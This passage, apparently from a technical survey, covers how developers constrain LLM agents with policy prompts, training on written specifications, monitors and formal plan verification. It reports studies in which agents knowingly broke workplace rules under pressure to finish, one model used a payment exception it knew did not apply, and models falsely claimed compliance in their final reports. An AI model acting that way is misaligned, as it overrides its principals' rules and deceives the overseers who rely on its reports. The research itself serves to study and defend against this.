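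The descriptions also contain false details. Those for the couplet, for example, included quotes from earlier text that did not exist. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were correct more often than specific claims, and that claims repeated at several points in the text were more likely to be true. These errors limit how a checker can use the descriptions. A description might correctly indicate that the agent is about to issue a refund but give the wrong amount, so the checker could not reliably enforce a rule against refunds above $500.

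Other tools have narrower purposes. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect an internal signal of reward hacking in real time. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved way to read the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning, but call the results preliminary. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on tools that turn internal activity into text, but these are not yet reliable enough to be the main defense.

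### The tool calls themselves

A requested tool call is the most dependable of these sources because the surrounding program carries out exactly what the request contains. But the request covers only one action, and earlier requests don't predict later ones well. The values that Okcu and colleagues inferred from their agent's moves predicted 45% of its moves in new situations after reasoning and 29% before reasoning. Random guessing among four moves would be right 25% of the time.

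An agent's broad pattern of work can be more predictable than its individual calls. Devstral-small usually reproduces a bug before it patches the code, so a developer could guess roughly what it will do next. But compliance with a norm may depend on a single exceptional call, which a general habit doesn't rule out.

A tool call also doesn't show why the agent is making it. An agent that deletes a log file may be freeing disk space or removing the record of a mistake. Developers could apply Ward and colleagues' behavioral test by running the agent again with plenty of free space and checking whether it still deletes the file. They would need many runs, because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt. This is practical before an agent is released, but much less so just before a real deletion.

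### A plan held by the surrounding program

Developers can have the program around the model store an intention instead of looking for one in the model. In *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, Nowaczyk (2025) proposes that a language model may draft plans, but the surrounding program should adopt, monitor and revise them according to explicit rules. The agent's intentions are then the structured plans and queued tool calls that the program has accepted.

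His main example is an agent that looks after the batteries in a fleet of electric vehicles. When one of them overheats, the process runs as follows:

1. The program turns the alert into a goal, which is to diagnose the problem.
2. The model suggests that fast charging in hot weather has unbalanced the battery cells. It drafts a plan to fetch detailed temperature data, simulate the battery and, if the risk is too high, reduce the vehicle's power and ask the operator to arrange a service stop.
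3. A verifier checks the explanation against known faults and the proposed tool calls against the operator's policy.
4. The program checks the details of each call and runs the simulation in an isolated environment.
5. If the predicted risk exceeds the limit, a supervising component authorizes the reduction in power, which it can reverse. If any check fails, it takes no action and alerts a person.

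A plan stored this way can play all three roles that Bratman gives intentions. The program can prompt the model to work out each unfinished step, reject a tool call that doesn't fit the plan, and allow a revision only for a stated reason, such as new evidence or a failed check. Norms can apply when the program adopts the plan, as they do in a BDI agent.

Nowaczyk argues from design principles and reports no experiment, but Oota and colleagues tested several programs of this type. They compared them with agents that had no plan or had a plan only in the prompt. These are the success rates for one model, DeepSeek-V4, on simulated household tasks and on software repairs:

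| How the agent used a plan | Household tasks | Software repairs |
|---|---|---|
| No explicit plan | 44% | 38% |
| Plan in the prompt only | 48% | 36% |
| Program ran a fixed plan | 56% | 37% |
| Program ran a plan and revised it after each step | 63% | 40% |
| Program divided the task into subgoals for separate workers | 84% | 44% |
| Program tried several plans and kept the best result | 92% | 40% |

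Holding the agent to a fixed plan helped somewhat with household tasks and made almost no difference to software repairs. Dividing up the task or making several attempts helped more. An agent that issues refunds can't carry out several plans for real and keep the best result, so the 92% has little relevance to it. When the model chose the type of plan for each household task, it succeeded in 72% of them, less than if the program had always divided the task into subgoals. This is a reason to let the program, or its developer, decide how the agent should plan.

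*Breaking the Chain* (2026) provides related evidence that a program follows a stored structure more faithfully than a model does. The researchers altered an intermediate structure that a model was supposed to derive its answer from. If the altered structure conflicted with the original information, the model might treat this as a mistake in the prompt and not follow the change. Answers followed the change much more consistently when a tool derived them from the structure.

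But a stored plan doesn't determine every action. If a step is "free up disk space", the program can ensure that the agent starts it at the right time, but the model still decides which files to delete. So the stored plan must be detailed enough to check against the norm, or the program must also check individual calls. The model must also be able to act only through the program.

### Norms about aims, steps and effects

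The wording of a norm determines which of these sources a checker needs. For example, a company worried about its agent's log files could write any of these rules:

| Subject of the ban | Rule | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Do not delete logs to hide a mistake | The agent's reason for the deletion |
| Step | Do not delete files in the log folder | The requested tool call |
| Effect | Do not make any log entry from the past 90 days unrecoverable | The requested tool call, a list of backups and a model of the call's effects |

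The ban on an aim matches the company's concern most closely, but the checker would have to infer the aim from the agent's reasoning or internal activity. Neither is reliable enough for deciding whether to allow a deletion. They are more useful for alerting a person to a suspicious case. Developers can still test for the aim before releasing the agent.

A ban on an aim can also be too narrow. Weld and Etzioni's agent deletes irreplaceable documents to bring disk use below 90%. By Ward and colleagues' definition, it doesn't intend to destroy the documents, because losing them doesn't help it reach its goal. A rule against intentionally destroying documents would therefore allow the deletion, while a rule against any action that destroys them would forbid it.

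The ban on a step is the easiest to check, but it would prevent the agent from deleting old logs. It might also miss a command that overwrites a log without deleting the file. The ban on an effect would avoid both problems only if the checker could predict what each command does.

If the surrounding program stores the plan, a norm can refer to that record instead of to the model's aims. In Dignum and colleagues' example, Al must tell Bob if he doesn't intend to do a task he promised to do. The rule could instead say that Al must tell Bob by Thursday noon unless the task is in Al's queue. A program can check this, but Al would still satisfy the rule if he left the task in the queue and never did it. Preventing that would require a deadline for the task itself.

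## Putting the rules in the prompt or in the training

The easiest way to constrain a language-model agent is to write the rules in ordinary language and rely on the model to plan accordingly. Developers can put the rules in the prompt or train the model to follow them. Neither method requires translating the policy into formulas or writing an effect model for each tool.

### Policy text in the prompt

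A policy in the prompt is part of the input each time the model chooses a tool call. A developer can change a rule by editing a sentence, and the change applies from the next query. But the policy affects the agent only through the model's choices, so if the model requests a forbidden call anyway, nothing in the basic loop stops it.

He and colleagues measured how often four models followed a policy under these conditions. The figures below are conformance rates, the share of tasks in which the agent violated no specification.

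| Model | Airline (50 tasks) | Retail (114 tasks) | Files and other software tools (43 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64% | 86% | 42% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58% | 90% | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58% | 89% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 88% | 56% |

Opus 4.6 completed the most tasks in all three sets, but it followed the policy clearly better than the other models only on the airline tasks. Even there, it completed 64% of the tasks in total but only 52% without a violation. Haiku 4.5 completed 58% in total and 30% without a violation, so it broke a rule in about half of the tasks it completed.

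The retail results look better than they are, because an agent that gives up early has fewer chances to break a rule. GPT-5.4-mini conformed in 86% of the retail tasks but completed only 27%. However, the researchers ran the models at low reasoning effort, and more reasoning might have improved the results. The same models reached 100% conformance with verified plans and a monitor that blocked violations.

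### Rules that the agent has to look up

Many organizations keep their rules in manuals that are too long or too scattered to copy into every prompt. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents follow such rules. The study ran agents on four models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, released in July 2026, and used 823 rules from the documentation of 12 open-source projects. Each agent had to fix a bug and prepare the fix for submission to the project.

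In one setting, the prompt included the web addresses of the project's rules and an instruction to look at them before starting. The agents tried to look at the rules in only 29% of runs and retrieved any of them in 13%. They followed 52% to 64% of the rules that applied, depending on the model and the program around it. In the other setting, the researchers collected the rules in a local file, which the agents opened in 92% of runs. Compliance rose, but only to 57% to 71%.

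These are percentages of rules, so they aren't comparable with He and colleagues' percentages of tasks. They are also approximate, because two human reviewers accepted only 87% of the automatic checks they sampled.

The file helped with some rules much more than others. With one of the two agent programs, compliance rose from 60% to 87% for rules about recording changes, but only from 84% to 85% for rules on coding style, probably because the models had already learned the usual style in training. Compliance with rules about AI-assisted contributions, such as disclosing the use of AI, rose from 15% to only 27%, so the agents' failure to find the rules was only part of the problem.

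### When the task requires a violation

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, tested 12 openly available models on 97 workplace scenarios in which the agent could finish its task only by breaking a rule. The user had no authority to lift the rule, so the agent should have stopped and reported back. In some runs the researchers also pressed the agent to finish, through instructions at the start and up to six automatic reminders. The average violation rates were:

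| Where the rule appeared | No pressure to finish | Pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

In one scenario, an agent had to pay out a research grant that needed two signatures and had only one. The payment tool had an exception option, meant for re-sending payments that a bank had returned. When the rule was in a document, Gemma 4 12B stopped twice and received a reminder each time. It then noted what the exception was for and used it anyway. When the user stated the rule, the same model received all six reminders and still refused to pay.

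The agents had usually seen the rules they broke. When they were under pressure to finish, 98% of their violations of document rules came after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen, and in 89% of a sample of these violations the agent had written the rule in its reasoning. The agents most often cited the user's goal as their reason for overriding a rule.

Lee and colleagues conclude that agents give more weight to rules in the user's instruction. That is plausible, but the two versions also differed in difficulty. The user's instruction identified the items the rule covered, whereas an agent reading the document had to work this out using its tools. This extra step may explain some of the gap.

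The averages also combine two very different groups of models. Without pressure, six models broke document rules in 50% to 66% of tasks, and the other six in 0.5% to 6.2%. Under pressure, the rates ranged from 1% for GLM 5.3 to 90% for gpt-oss-120b. A developer can therefore greatly reduce violations by choosing a different model, though the study included no proprietary ones.

Whether a language model follows a rule or pursues a conflicting goal depends on its training and on the wording of the prompt. Unlike some BDI agents, it stores no ranking of rules against goals, so developers can discover which takes priority only by testing.

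### Training on written principles

Training suits rules that should apply in every conversation. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, first published in 2022, the written principles guide the model in producing its own training data:

1. The model answers a prompt, criticizes its answer in light of one of the principles, and rewrites it.
2. The developers train the model on the rewritten answers.
3. A model compares pairs of new answers and picks the one that fits a principle better.
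4. The developers use these choices to reward the model in reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from 2024, trains a model to reason about the rules before it answers. The model first receives the relevant parts of a specification in its prompt and writes out reasoning that applies them. A second model, which also has the text, grades the results. The developers then remove the specification from the prompts and train on the best examples, so that the model learns to recall the rules without seeing them. Reinforcement learning follows, with rewards from a grader that has the specification. OpenAI developed the method mainly for answers in conversation, not for long series of tool calls.

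OpenAI describes the behavior it wants from its models in its public Model Spec, which it rewrote on October 29, 2026, around five values. The most basic is being faithful to what people intend. The others are limiting harm, being honest and open, helping people make their own decisions, and acting with care. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI made the change because more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

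The revision also limits that judgment. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that warns against following instructions only literally, which will fail in cases nobody anticipated, and against privately deciding what people "really" want, which takes the decision away from them. For example, if a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret it, but the user decides. When instructions conflict, a chain of command determines whether those from OpenAI, the developer or the user take priority.

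Under one new provision, the model should not get around a restriction through delegation or indirect action. This would cover the cleaning robot that takes down a "classified" sign so it can enter the room. The provision would be hard to write as a formula because someone would have to list the indirect routes in advance. It is less clear whether training can teach it. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about difficult cases.

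OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect its Model Spec and that it is still exploring new training methods, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

### How closely trained models follow their specification

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested OpenAI's models against an earlier version of the Spec, using 596 short conversations. In one, the developer has told the model to reply with a single haiku, but the user wants three to choose from. The model complies with the Spec if it writes only one. GPT-5 Thinking graded every answer using the Spec and a short scoring guide.

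GPT-4o complied with the Spec in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Part of the improvement over GPT-4o may be due to changes made to the Spec after GPT-4o was trained. GPT-5 Thinking also did the grading, which may have been biased toward its own interpretation of the rules. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously. The test covered simple, everyday conversations and did not include agents using tools.

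Models do worse under pressure. *BMMS* (2026) reports that GPT-4o violated the Model Spec's hard constraints in 41.5% of tests that applied pressure, and the newer GPT-5.5 did so in 31.7%. Two models with no connection to the Spec violated the same rules less often, in 22.0% and 23.2% of tests. GPT-4o, unlike GPT-5.5, is older than the version of the Spec used in the test. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on the Spec, since the models differ in many other ways, but it does suggest that a company's written rule is weak evidence of how well its own models will follow it.

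### Drawing the right conclusion from a rule

An agent that tries to obey a rule can still misunderstand what follows from it. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested five models from 2024 on two tasks. In the first, the model read one statement and judged whether another followed from it. For example, "it is mandatory not to litter" follows from "you are not permitted to litter". This task had 640 problems in 11 logical patterns. The second had 480 problems with two premises each, half of them valid, so guessing would score about 50%. These are the results for four of the models, with and without a worked example of each pattern in the prompt:

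| Model | One premise, no examples | One premise, with examples | Two premises, no examples | Two premises, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84% | 97% | 78% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 81% | 87% | 70% | 82% |
| Phi-4 | 83% | 81% | 76% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 73% | 56% | 47% |

The two-premise problems were hardest when they involved negation. In one invalid pattern, the premises are that Mia must submit assignments if she is a first-year student and that she is not a first-year student, and the conclusion is that she doesn't have to submit them. This doesn't follow, because another rule might require her to. An agent could make the same mistake with refunds. If refunds above $500 need a manager's approval, it might conclude that a $300 refund on a sale item needs none, even though a second rule requires approval for every refund on a sale item.

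The models also did better when a statement agreed with common sense. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4o judged 94% of such one-premise problems correctly, but only 72% of those that contradicted common sense, such as "it is not obligatory to care for your children." This bias could lead an agent to misapply a deliberately unusual policy.

Some of the errors are debatable. GPT-4o denied that "you can choose to take care of your health" follows from "you must take care of your health." Ozeki and colleagues count this as a mistake because whatever is obligatory is also permitted, but "can choose to" suggests that a person may also choose not to. The models are also two years old, and current ones reason much better.

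Recent small models still misjudge what a policy allows. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) reports that adding an earlier, correct decision to the prompt reduced the share of runs without a violation from 94.5% to 47.1% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, but only from 100% to 98.9% for Qwen3.8-27B. When the researchers had models give a verdict before each tool call, most of those that went on to release a restricted item judged the release to be allowed. Repeating the rule would probably do little for these models, which applied it wrongly, or for Lee and colleagues' agents, which often knew the rule and overrode it.

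### Broad coverage without a guarantee

The main advantage of training is that it can cover situations nobody has written a formula for. Tummala and Inclezan's simulated car stopped for pedestrians but approached them at 85 mph, because its absolute limit only prohibited failing to stop. A model with a general tendency to avoid endangering people might reject that plan without a specific rule against it.

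Training also affects which plans the model proposes. The coding agents followed most style rules without having read them, because they would have written compliant code anyway. A checker can only reject a bad plan after the model has proposed it, so if the model keeps proposing bad plans, the task never gets done.

But an agent that tends to comply will still break the rule sometimes. Suppose it follows a rule 99% of the time, and each case is independent. Over 100 cases, the chance that it never breaks the rule is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. This failure rate may be acceptable for a rule about code formatting, but not for one against destroying medical records.

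An agent may also comply with rules less often in use than in tests. Instructions that pressed gpt-oss-120b to finish its task raised its rate of violating document rules from 65% to 90%, so a developer who tested it without them would have underestimated the risk. Lee and colleagues note that such instructions are common in agents' prompts.

Nobody can tell from the policy text or the training whether an agent's next action will comply. The agent's reasoning is weak evidence, since many agents wrote down a rule and then broke it. Its account afterwards can also be false. In 12 of 20 sampled violations by Gemma 4 26B, the model claimed in its final report that it had complied.

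Developers therefore need a check outside the model for rules where a single violation would be serious, even if the model usually complies. Other rules are too local to train into a model. Of the projects Dang and colleagues studied, Django requires an issue number in the message that accompanies each change, while Flask prohibits one. An agent that works on both has to get each project's rule from its prompt or the project's files, and a short program can check the message before the agent submits it.

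## Getting a plan from a language model and verifying it

When asked for a plan, a language model usually writes a numbered list in ordinary language. A person can follow a step such as "cancel the booking if the customer is eligible", but a program can't determine which tool the step will use or what makes a customer eligible. To verify the plan before the agent acts, developers need it in a format that a program can read, and the format they choose limits what the program can prove.

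### Four formats for a plan

The simplest format for a plan is a flat list of actions, such as "look up the reservation, check for flown flights, cancel". *VeriPlan* (2025) translates a language model's list into the input language of PRISM, a model checker (a program that examines every state a system can reach). PRISM checks each state against rules written in temporal logic. If the plan breaks any rules, *VeriPlan* reports them to the user and to the language model, which writes a new plan.

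A flat list of steps is easy to check because it has only one possible run, but it can't contain alternatives. If the agent doesn't yet know whether the customer has flown, the list must still either include the cancellation or leave it out.

*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) starts from a plan in prose. A language model converts the plan into a Kripke structure, which is a graph of states labeled with the facts that hold in each, and writes the expected behavior in temporal logic. A model checker then compares the two. The comparison is exact, but it covers only the translation, so if the language model omits a step while translating, the checker may approve a plan that differs from the agent's.

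Developers can also have a classical planner produce the plan. In *LLM+P*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write only the PDDL problem file, which states the starting situation and the goal. A human expert supplied the domain file, and the planner searched for a plan. In one problem, a robot had to restack five blocks. GPT-4's own plan failed at the fourth step, which put a block on top of one that was already covered. When GPT-4 wrote the problem file instead, without an example, it invented a term for the empty robot arm and left out the fact that the bottom block was on the table. With one worked example in the prompt, it wrote a usable file and the planner solved the problem.

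Given one example, GPT-4 solved 30% of 20 blocksworld problems by itself and 90% with the planner. Without the example, GPT-4 and the planner together solved no problems in any of seven domains. These results are for a 2023 model, but any model may misstate the user's problem in the file it writes, and the planner will then solve the wrong problem. A classical planner also needs to know the starting situation, so it can't make a plan that depends on information the agent still has to look up. He et al. add that LLM+P describes states only with simple facts, not richer types of data. It is therefore poorly suited to rules about amounts and times.

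Other developers use frameworks such as LangGraph to lay out an agent's work as a workflow graph. Each node is a step, such as a model call, a tool call, a choice between branches or a human approval, and each edge is an allowed transition. The developer writes the graph once, so the model doesn't have to produce a new plan for every request.

In Soteria, a system by He and colleagues, the model instead writes each plan in a small programming language. A plan consists of states. In each state, the agent can make a tool call, store the result in a variable and move to another state. If several moves are possible, conditions called guards, such as "the booking is at most 24 hours old", determine which one the agent may take. The plan ends in an accepting state if the agent has completed the task, or in a halting state if the agent cannot safely continue.

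When a decision is hard to write as a guard, a Soteria plan can include a question for the model, such as which flights to choose, and a condition on the answer, such as enough seats for all the passengers. The verifier assumes that the answer will meet the condition, and the program checks that it does once the model has answered.

| Format | Author | What it can express | What a program can prove |
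|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | The model | One sequence of actions | This sequence breaks no rule about its order or its states |
| Problem file for a planner | The model, with an expert's description of the actions | A starting situation and a goal | The resulting plan reaches the goal, if both files are right |
| Workflow graph | The developer | Branches, loops and human approvals, but not the data that decides between branches | No path gets stuck or skips a required step |
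| Plan language with guards | The model | Branches that depend on tool results | Every run meets the tools' requirements, reaches an end and follows rules about order, matching values and the origin of data |

### Finding defects in a workflow graph

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that extracts workflow graphs from four agent frameworks and checks them for defects. In one example, a developer of an email-sorting agent adds a step for drafting replies to normal-priority messages but forgets to connect it to the sending step. The tool reports the path from the start to the draft, where the agent would silently stop. An ordinary test would reveal the mistake only if it included a normal-priority message.

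To check a rule about order, Agentproof turns it into an automaton, a simple machine that changes state as events occur and has one state for "violated". It then explores every reachable pair of a graph node and an automaton state. If a pair includes the violated state, the path leading to it is a counterexample. The search is small because the number of pairs is at most the number of nodes times the number of automaton states.

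Xavier and colleagues ran Agentproof on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 nodes. Five had structural defects. Two of these contained dead ends, and another, a brainstorming agent, looped with no way to finish. Ten workflows had no human approval step, although the researchers acknowledge that some may not need one. They wrote the workflows themselves and deliberately included typical mistakes, so the results show which defects Agentproof can detect, not how common those defects are. In one workflow, the exhaustive search found a missing review that ten random runs had not reached. The structural checks were fast, taking about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes.

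The main weakness of this approach is that the graph leaves out the data. Agentproof treats every branch as possible, so it may report a path that no real run could take. It also uses the names of tools but not their inputs, so it could establish that a check for flown flights comes before every cancellation, but not that the two concern the same reservation.

The labels on the nodes can be wrong too. The basic approval check passes if the graph contains a human step anywhere, while a stricter version looks for paths that reach a sensitive tool without passing through one. But in LangGraph, Agentproof identifies a human step by the word "human" in its name. It would miss an approval step called "manager_signoff" and might count an automated step called "humanize_reply" as an approval.

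### Verifying the plan to cancel reservation RES123

Soteria's plans include the data, so its verifier can check more. Suppose a customer asks to cancel reservation RES123. In a simplified version of the airline's policy, the agent may cancel only if no flight has been flown and the customer booked within the past 24 hours. The model writes this plan, in which rid is the reservation number, resv the reservation record and hrs the age of the booking in hours:

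| State | Facts known on arrival | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOOKUP | rid is a valid reservation number | Look up rid and store the record as resv | CHECK_AGE |
| CHECK_AGE | The above, and resv is the record for rid | Calculate hrs from resv | CHECK_RULES |
| CHECK_RULES | The above, and hrs is the booking's age | None | DO_CANCEL if hrs ≤ 24, otherwise NOT_PERMITTED |
| DO_CANCEL | The above, and hrs ≤ 24 | Cancel rid | DONE |
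| DONE | The above, and the reservation is canceled | None (accepting) | – |
| NOT_PERMITTED | The facts at CHECK_RULES, and hrs > 24 | None (halting) | – |

The verifier does not run the tools, so it has no actual value for hrs. Instead it works out a formula for each state, written Σ, that covers every value the variables could have there. When the plan moves from state s to state s′, the verifier adds the guard g on that move and whatever the tool's description guarantees about its result. In simplified form:

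Σ(s′) = Σ(s) ∧ g ∧ guaranteed result

Here ∧ means "and". If several moves lead to the same state, the verifier joins their formulas with "or", since the agent could have arrived by any of them.

It uses these formulas to check the tool calls. Each tool has a contract, made up of a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its result. For a call with precondition P, the verifier has to prove:

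Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P

The inputs to the call will be acceptable whatever the agent has found out by that point. For example, if the cancellation tool requires a valid reservation number, the call passes the check because the plan starts with a valid number and never changes it.

The verifier also looks for dead ends. At a state with guards g₁ to gₙ, at least one guard must be true in every possible case:

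Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ

where ∨ means "or". The guards at CHECK_RULES are hrs ≤ 24 and hrs > 24, which cover every number. If the model had written hrs < 24 and hrs > 24, the agent would be stuck with a booking exactly 24 hours old, and the verifier would reject the plan. It would also reject a plan with a state that no run can reach, such as a branch after DO_CANCEL for bookings more than 48 hours old.

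The plan passes these checks but breaks the policy. To detect this, the verifier needs a history of calls as well as the current facts. It adds three things that exist only within the proof: a step counter, a log of calls for each tool named in a rule, and a record of which tool results each variable's value depends on. At every end state, it tries to prove the flown-flight rule from the logs. Each entry in the cancellation log must have an earlier entry in the log of flown-flight checks with the same reservation number and the result "true".

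| End state | Cancellation log | Flown-flight log | Flown-flight rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT_PERMITTED | Empty | Empty | Satisfied |
| DONE | One entry, for RES123 | Empty | Violated |

At NOT_PERMITTED, the rule holds because the agent has canceled nothing. At DONE, the rule fails because the cancellation needs a matching check and the log that would record it is empty. Dafny, the automated verifier that Soteria uses for these proofs, reports the failure. Soteria then rejects the plan and sends the model a message identifying the rule. The agent has not yet called any tool, not even the one that looks up the reservation.

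To repair the plan, the model has to add a guard as well as a check that the customer hasn't already flown. The check might return "false", and the proof has to cover that case, so the guard must allow the cancellation only if the result is "true". The plan also needs another route, such as a move to NOT_PERMITTED, for customers who have already flown, because otherwise the guard would create a dead end.

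The verifier uses the record of where values come from to enforce the rule that a refund's amount must depend on an earlier lookup. If the plan copies the amount from resv, the record links the amount to the lookup. If a later step sets the amount to 500, the verifier deletes the link and then rejects a refund of that amount.

Soteria gives the model up to eight retries, each with the error from the previous attempt and advice on that type of mistake. Some correct plans may still fail because Dafny can run out of time before it completes a proof. Soteria also rejects any plan that loops back to an earlier state, although a special command can repeat an action for each item in a list. If no attempt passes every check, Soteria continues with the plan that came closest and relies on checks during execution.

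### Reusing verified sub-plans

A customer may ask in one request to cancel a reservation, get a refund and book another flight. A single plan would need many states, and the model would have to get every rule right at once. He and colleagues therefore prepare a library of sub-plans, one for each standard procedure, and verify them in advance. Each sub-plan has a contract like a tool's. The cancellation sub-plan, for example, requires a valid reservation number and guarantees that the reservation ends up either canceled or unchanged.

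For a new request, the model writes only a short plan that calls the sub-plans in order. The verifier relies on their contracts and does not examine their internal steps again. Any fact a later step needs must therefore appear in a contract. For example, if the refund depends on whether the cancellation succeeded, the cancellation's contract must include that result.

The researchers tested the library on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini. Soteria writes a new plan at each turn of a conversation, so they counted planning turns:

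| | With sub-plans | Without sub-plans |
|---|---|---|
| Plans verified within the retry limit | 65 of 68 (96%) | 38 of 60 (63%) |
| Plans verified at the first attempt | 48.5% | 23.3% |
| Median number of states in a plan | 8 | 11 |

The remaining failures were also easier to repair. Without sub-plans, the model kept breaking policy rules from one attempt to the next, because fixing the violations meant redesigning the plan. With sub-plans, most failures were syntax errors. The comparison covers one model in one domain, and the number of conversation turns differed between the two conditions, but the difference in results is large. It is also plausible, since sub-plans spare the model from writing the parts of the plan where most of the rules apply.

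Planning added little delay. Across the four models in the main experiment, the median planning time ranged from 0.4 to 2.7 seconds per turn, though the slowest 1% of turns took about 5 to 8 seconds or more.

### Asking a language model to judge the plan

A language model can judge a plan in ordinary language without the contracts, formulas and plan format that formal verification requires. It can also flag mistakes that nobody has written a rule against.

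Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025), in *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, tested this on sequences of household actions that people had carried out in a simulator. One model, the judge, flagged unnecessary and missing steps. Another model revised the sequence, and the two repeated this until the judge flagged nothing more or they had completed five rounds. In one case, the judge removed a step in which someone cooking a meal picked up a remote control.

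The process settled within one round for 62% of sequences, within two for 89% and within three for 96.5%. But "settled" means only that the judge stopped objecting. To measure accuracy, the researchers compared the objections with human annotations of 1,408 actions:

| Judge | Errors it found | Objections that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT o4-mini | 85–90% | 80–91% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 84–89% | 96–99% |
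| LLaMA 4 Scout | 75–81% | 89–93% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62–68% | 98–100% |

The ranges cover different models in the role of reviser. A simple rule-based checker found only 22% of the errors, and 71% of its objections were correct. The judges did much better, but even the best missed about one error in ten. They tended to overlook connections between distant steps, such as when someone picked up an object long before using it. They also objected to some necessary repetition, such as picking up a second plate when setting the table. Dantas and colleagues rate 12 of their 38 studies, including this one, as having a high risk of bias.

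*VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) combines a judge with temporal logic. A language model first translates the task into a formula. A judge then checks each step of the plan in turn, along with up to five steps on either side, and decides whether to keep, move or remove the step or to add another before it. On 71 household tasks, with a Claude model as the judge, the average number of ordering errors per plan fell from 16.48 to 9.47. The number of missing actions hardly changed, falling from 10.28 to 10.17.

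The logic contributed very little. Without the formula, the judge still reduced ordering errors to 9.80. This is unsurprising because the system uses the formula only to supply terms for the judge's prompt, and no program tests the plan against it. The formula may also be too weak to help. In the paper's example of making tea, it requires the robot to heat water, add tea and serve, but in any order, so a plan that serves the tea before heating the water would satisfy it.

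The error counts are hard to interpret as well, because Grigorev and colleagues compared each plan with a single reference plan, position by position. If a plan leaves out the first step but is otherwise perfect, every later step is in the wrong position and counts as an ordering error. A different but equally good way to make tea would also score badly.

Nguyen's *VerAct* reports a much worse result for model-based checking, in experiments with exact constraints such as medication limits, financial thresholds and the required order of steps. Having language models verify their own actions lowered performance by 41%, mainly through confusion about time (62.9%) and arithmetic errors (33.5%). In VerAct, a language model proposes actions and a symbolic program checks that they are safe. It succeeded in 80.1% of 28,080 episodes across four models and violated no constraints.

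The absence of violations is expected, since a correct symbolic checker blocks every action that breaks a constraint it can evaluate. The success rate is more informative, because a checker that blocked everything would also prevent every violation.

The difference between these studies is most likely due to the type of question. Deciding whether a cook needs a remote control takes common sense, which is hard to write down as rules. A program can reliably check whether a fourth dose would exceed a daily limit, because that takes addition and a record of times. An airline's policy contains mostly questions of the second type, although a rule such as "be considerate to bereaved customers" would need a judge.

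The studies also measured different things. The two household studies scored how closely the checks or the revised plans matched a human annotation or a reference plan, so a judge could score well while missing some errors. In VerAct, a wrong verdict could make the task fail, and such errors add up over a long task.

Finally, the household plans Grigorev and colleagues used had plenty of room for improvement, since small models wrote them and they differed from the reference almost everywhere. A judge is more likely to make plans worse when they are already mostly correct. Newer models are better at arithmetic and would probably do better on Nguyen's constraints, but a program would still use less compute and be more consistent for checking a sum.

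Models can also write the checks themselves. In *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a planning model divides a problem into subtasks and writes tests for each, either as Python code or as instructions for a judge. With GPT-4.1 as the planner, the system solved 41.2% of a set of olympiad mathematics problems, compared with 29.0% when a general judge checked the work using only the subtask's instructions. But with o3 as the planner, the system scored lower with the planner's tests than with the general judge on a question-answering benchmark, at 55.8% against 65.8%. The tests run after each subtask, and the agent tries again if one fails, so the method suits calculations better than actions that are hard to undo, such as payments.

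### What a proof takes for granted

A proof about a plan, like the guarantees of a norm-aware planner, depends on the tools' descriptions being true. Suppose the tool that calculates a booking's age ignores time zones. Soteria could prove that the agent cancels only when hrs is at most 24, and the agent could still cancel a booking made 30 hours ago. Soteria compares each result with the tool's contract and aborts if they disagree, but only after the tool has run. This check would also miss the error if the contract were too imprecise, for example if it guaranteed only a positive number. Agentproof similarly depends on the extracted graph being accurate. Some frameworks let an agent change its workflow while it runs, and the earlier result may not hold for the new graph.

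The formulas must also express what the people who wrote them intended. One of Agentproof's sample policies is supposed to ensure that software deployments have approval, but its formula requires an approval after each deployment and before the next one. An agent that deploys first and obtains approval a day later would satisfy it, although such a rule is normally meant to require approval beforehand. A verifier can't detect this kind of mistake because it checks only whether the formula is satisfied.

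Finally, someone must be able to foresee the plan in enough detail to verify it. In *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, Daneshi, Patra and colleagues had a classical planner arrange a trip and passed each booking to a language-model agent. The planner worked with locations and means of transportation, while the agent found actual flights, prices and check-in times. An agent could complete a booking and still make the rest of the plan impossible, for example by choosing a flight that arrived too late for the next step. The system therefore checks the situation after every booking and replans if necessary. A verifier would have to check each new plan too, taking into account the bookings already made.

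Branches can cover some of this uncertainty if the planner can list the possible outcomes. Looking up a reservation has few outcomes that matter, but searching for the cause of a software bug has many. A coding agent can't specify its edits before it has found the bug, so a verifier could prove that the agent will run the tests after editing, but not that the edit will leave the customer database intact.

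## Holding the agent to the plan that was approved

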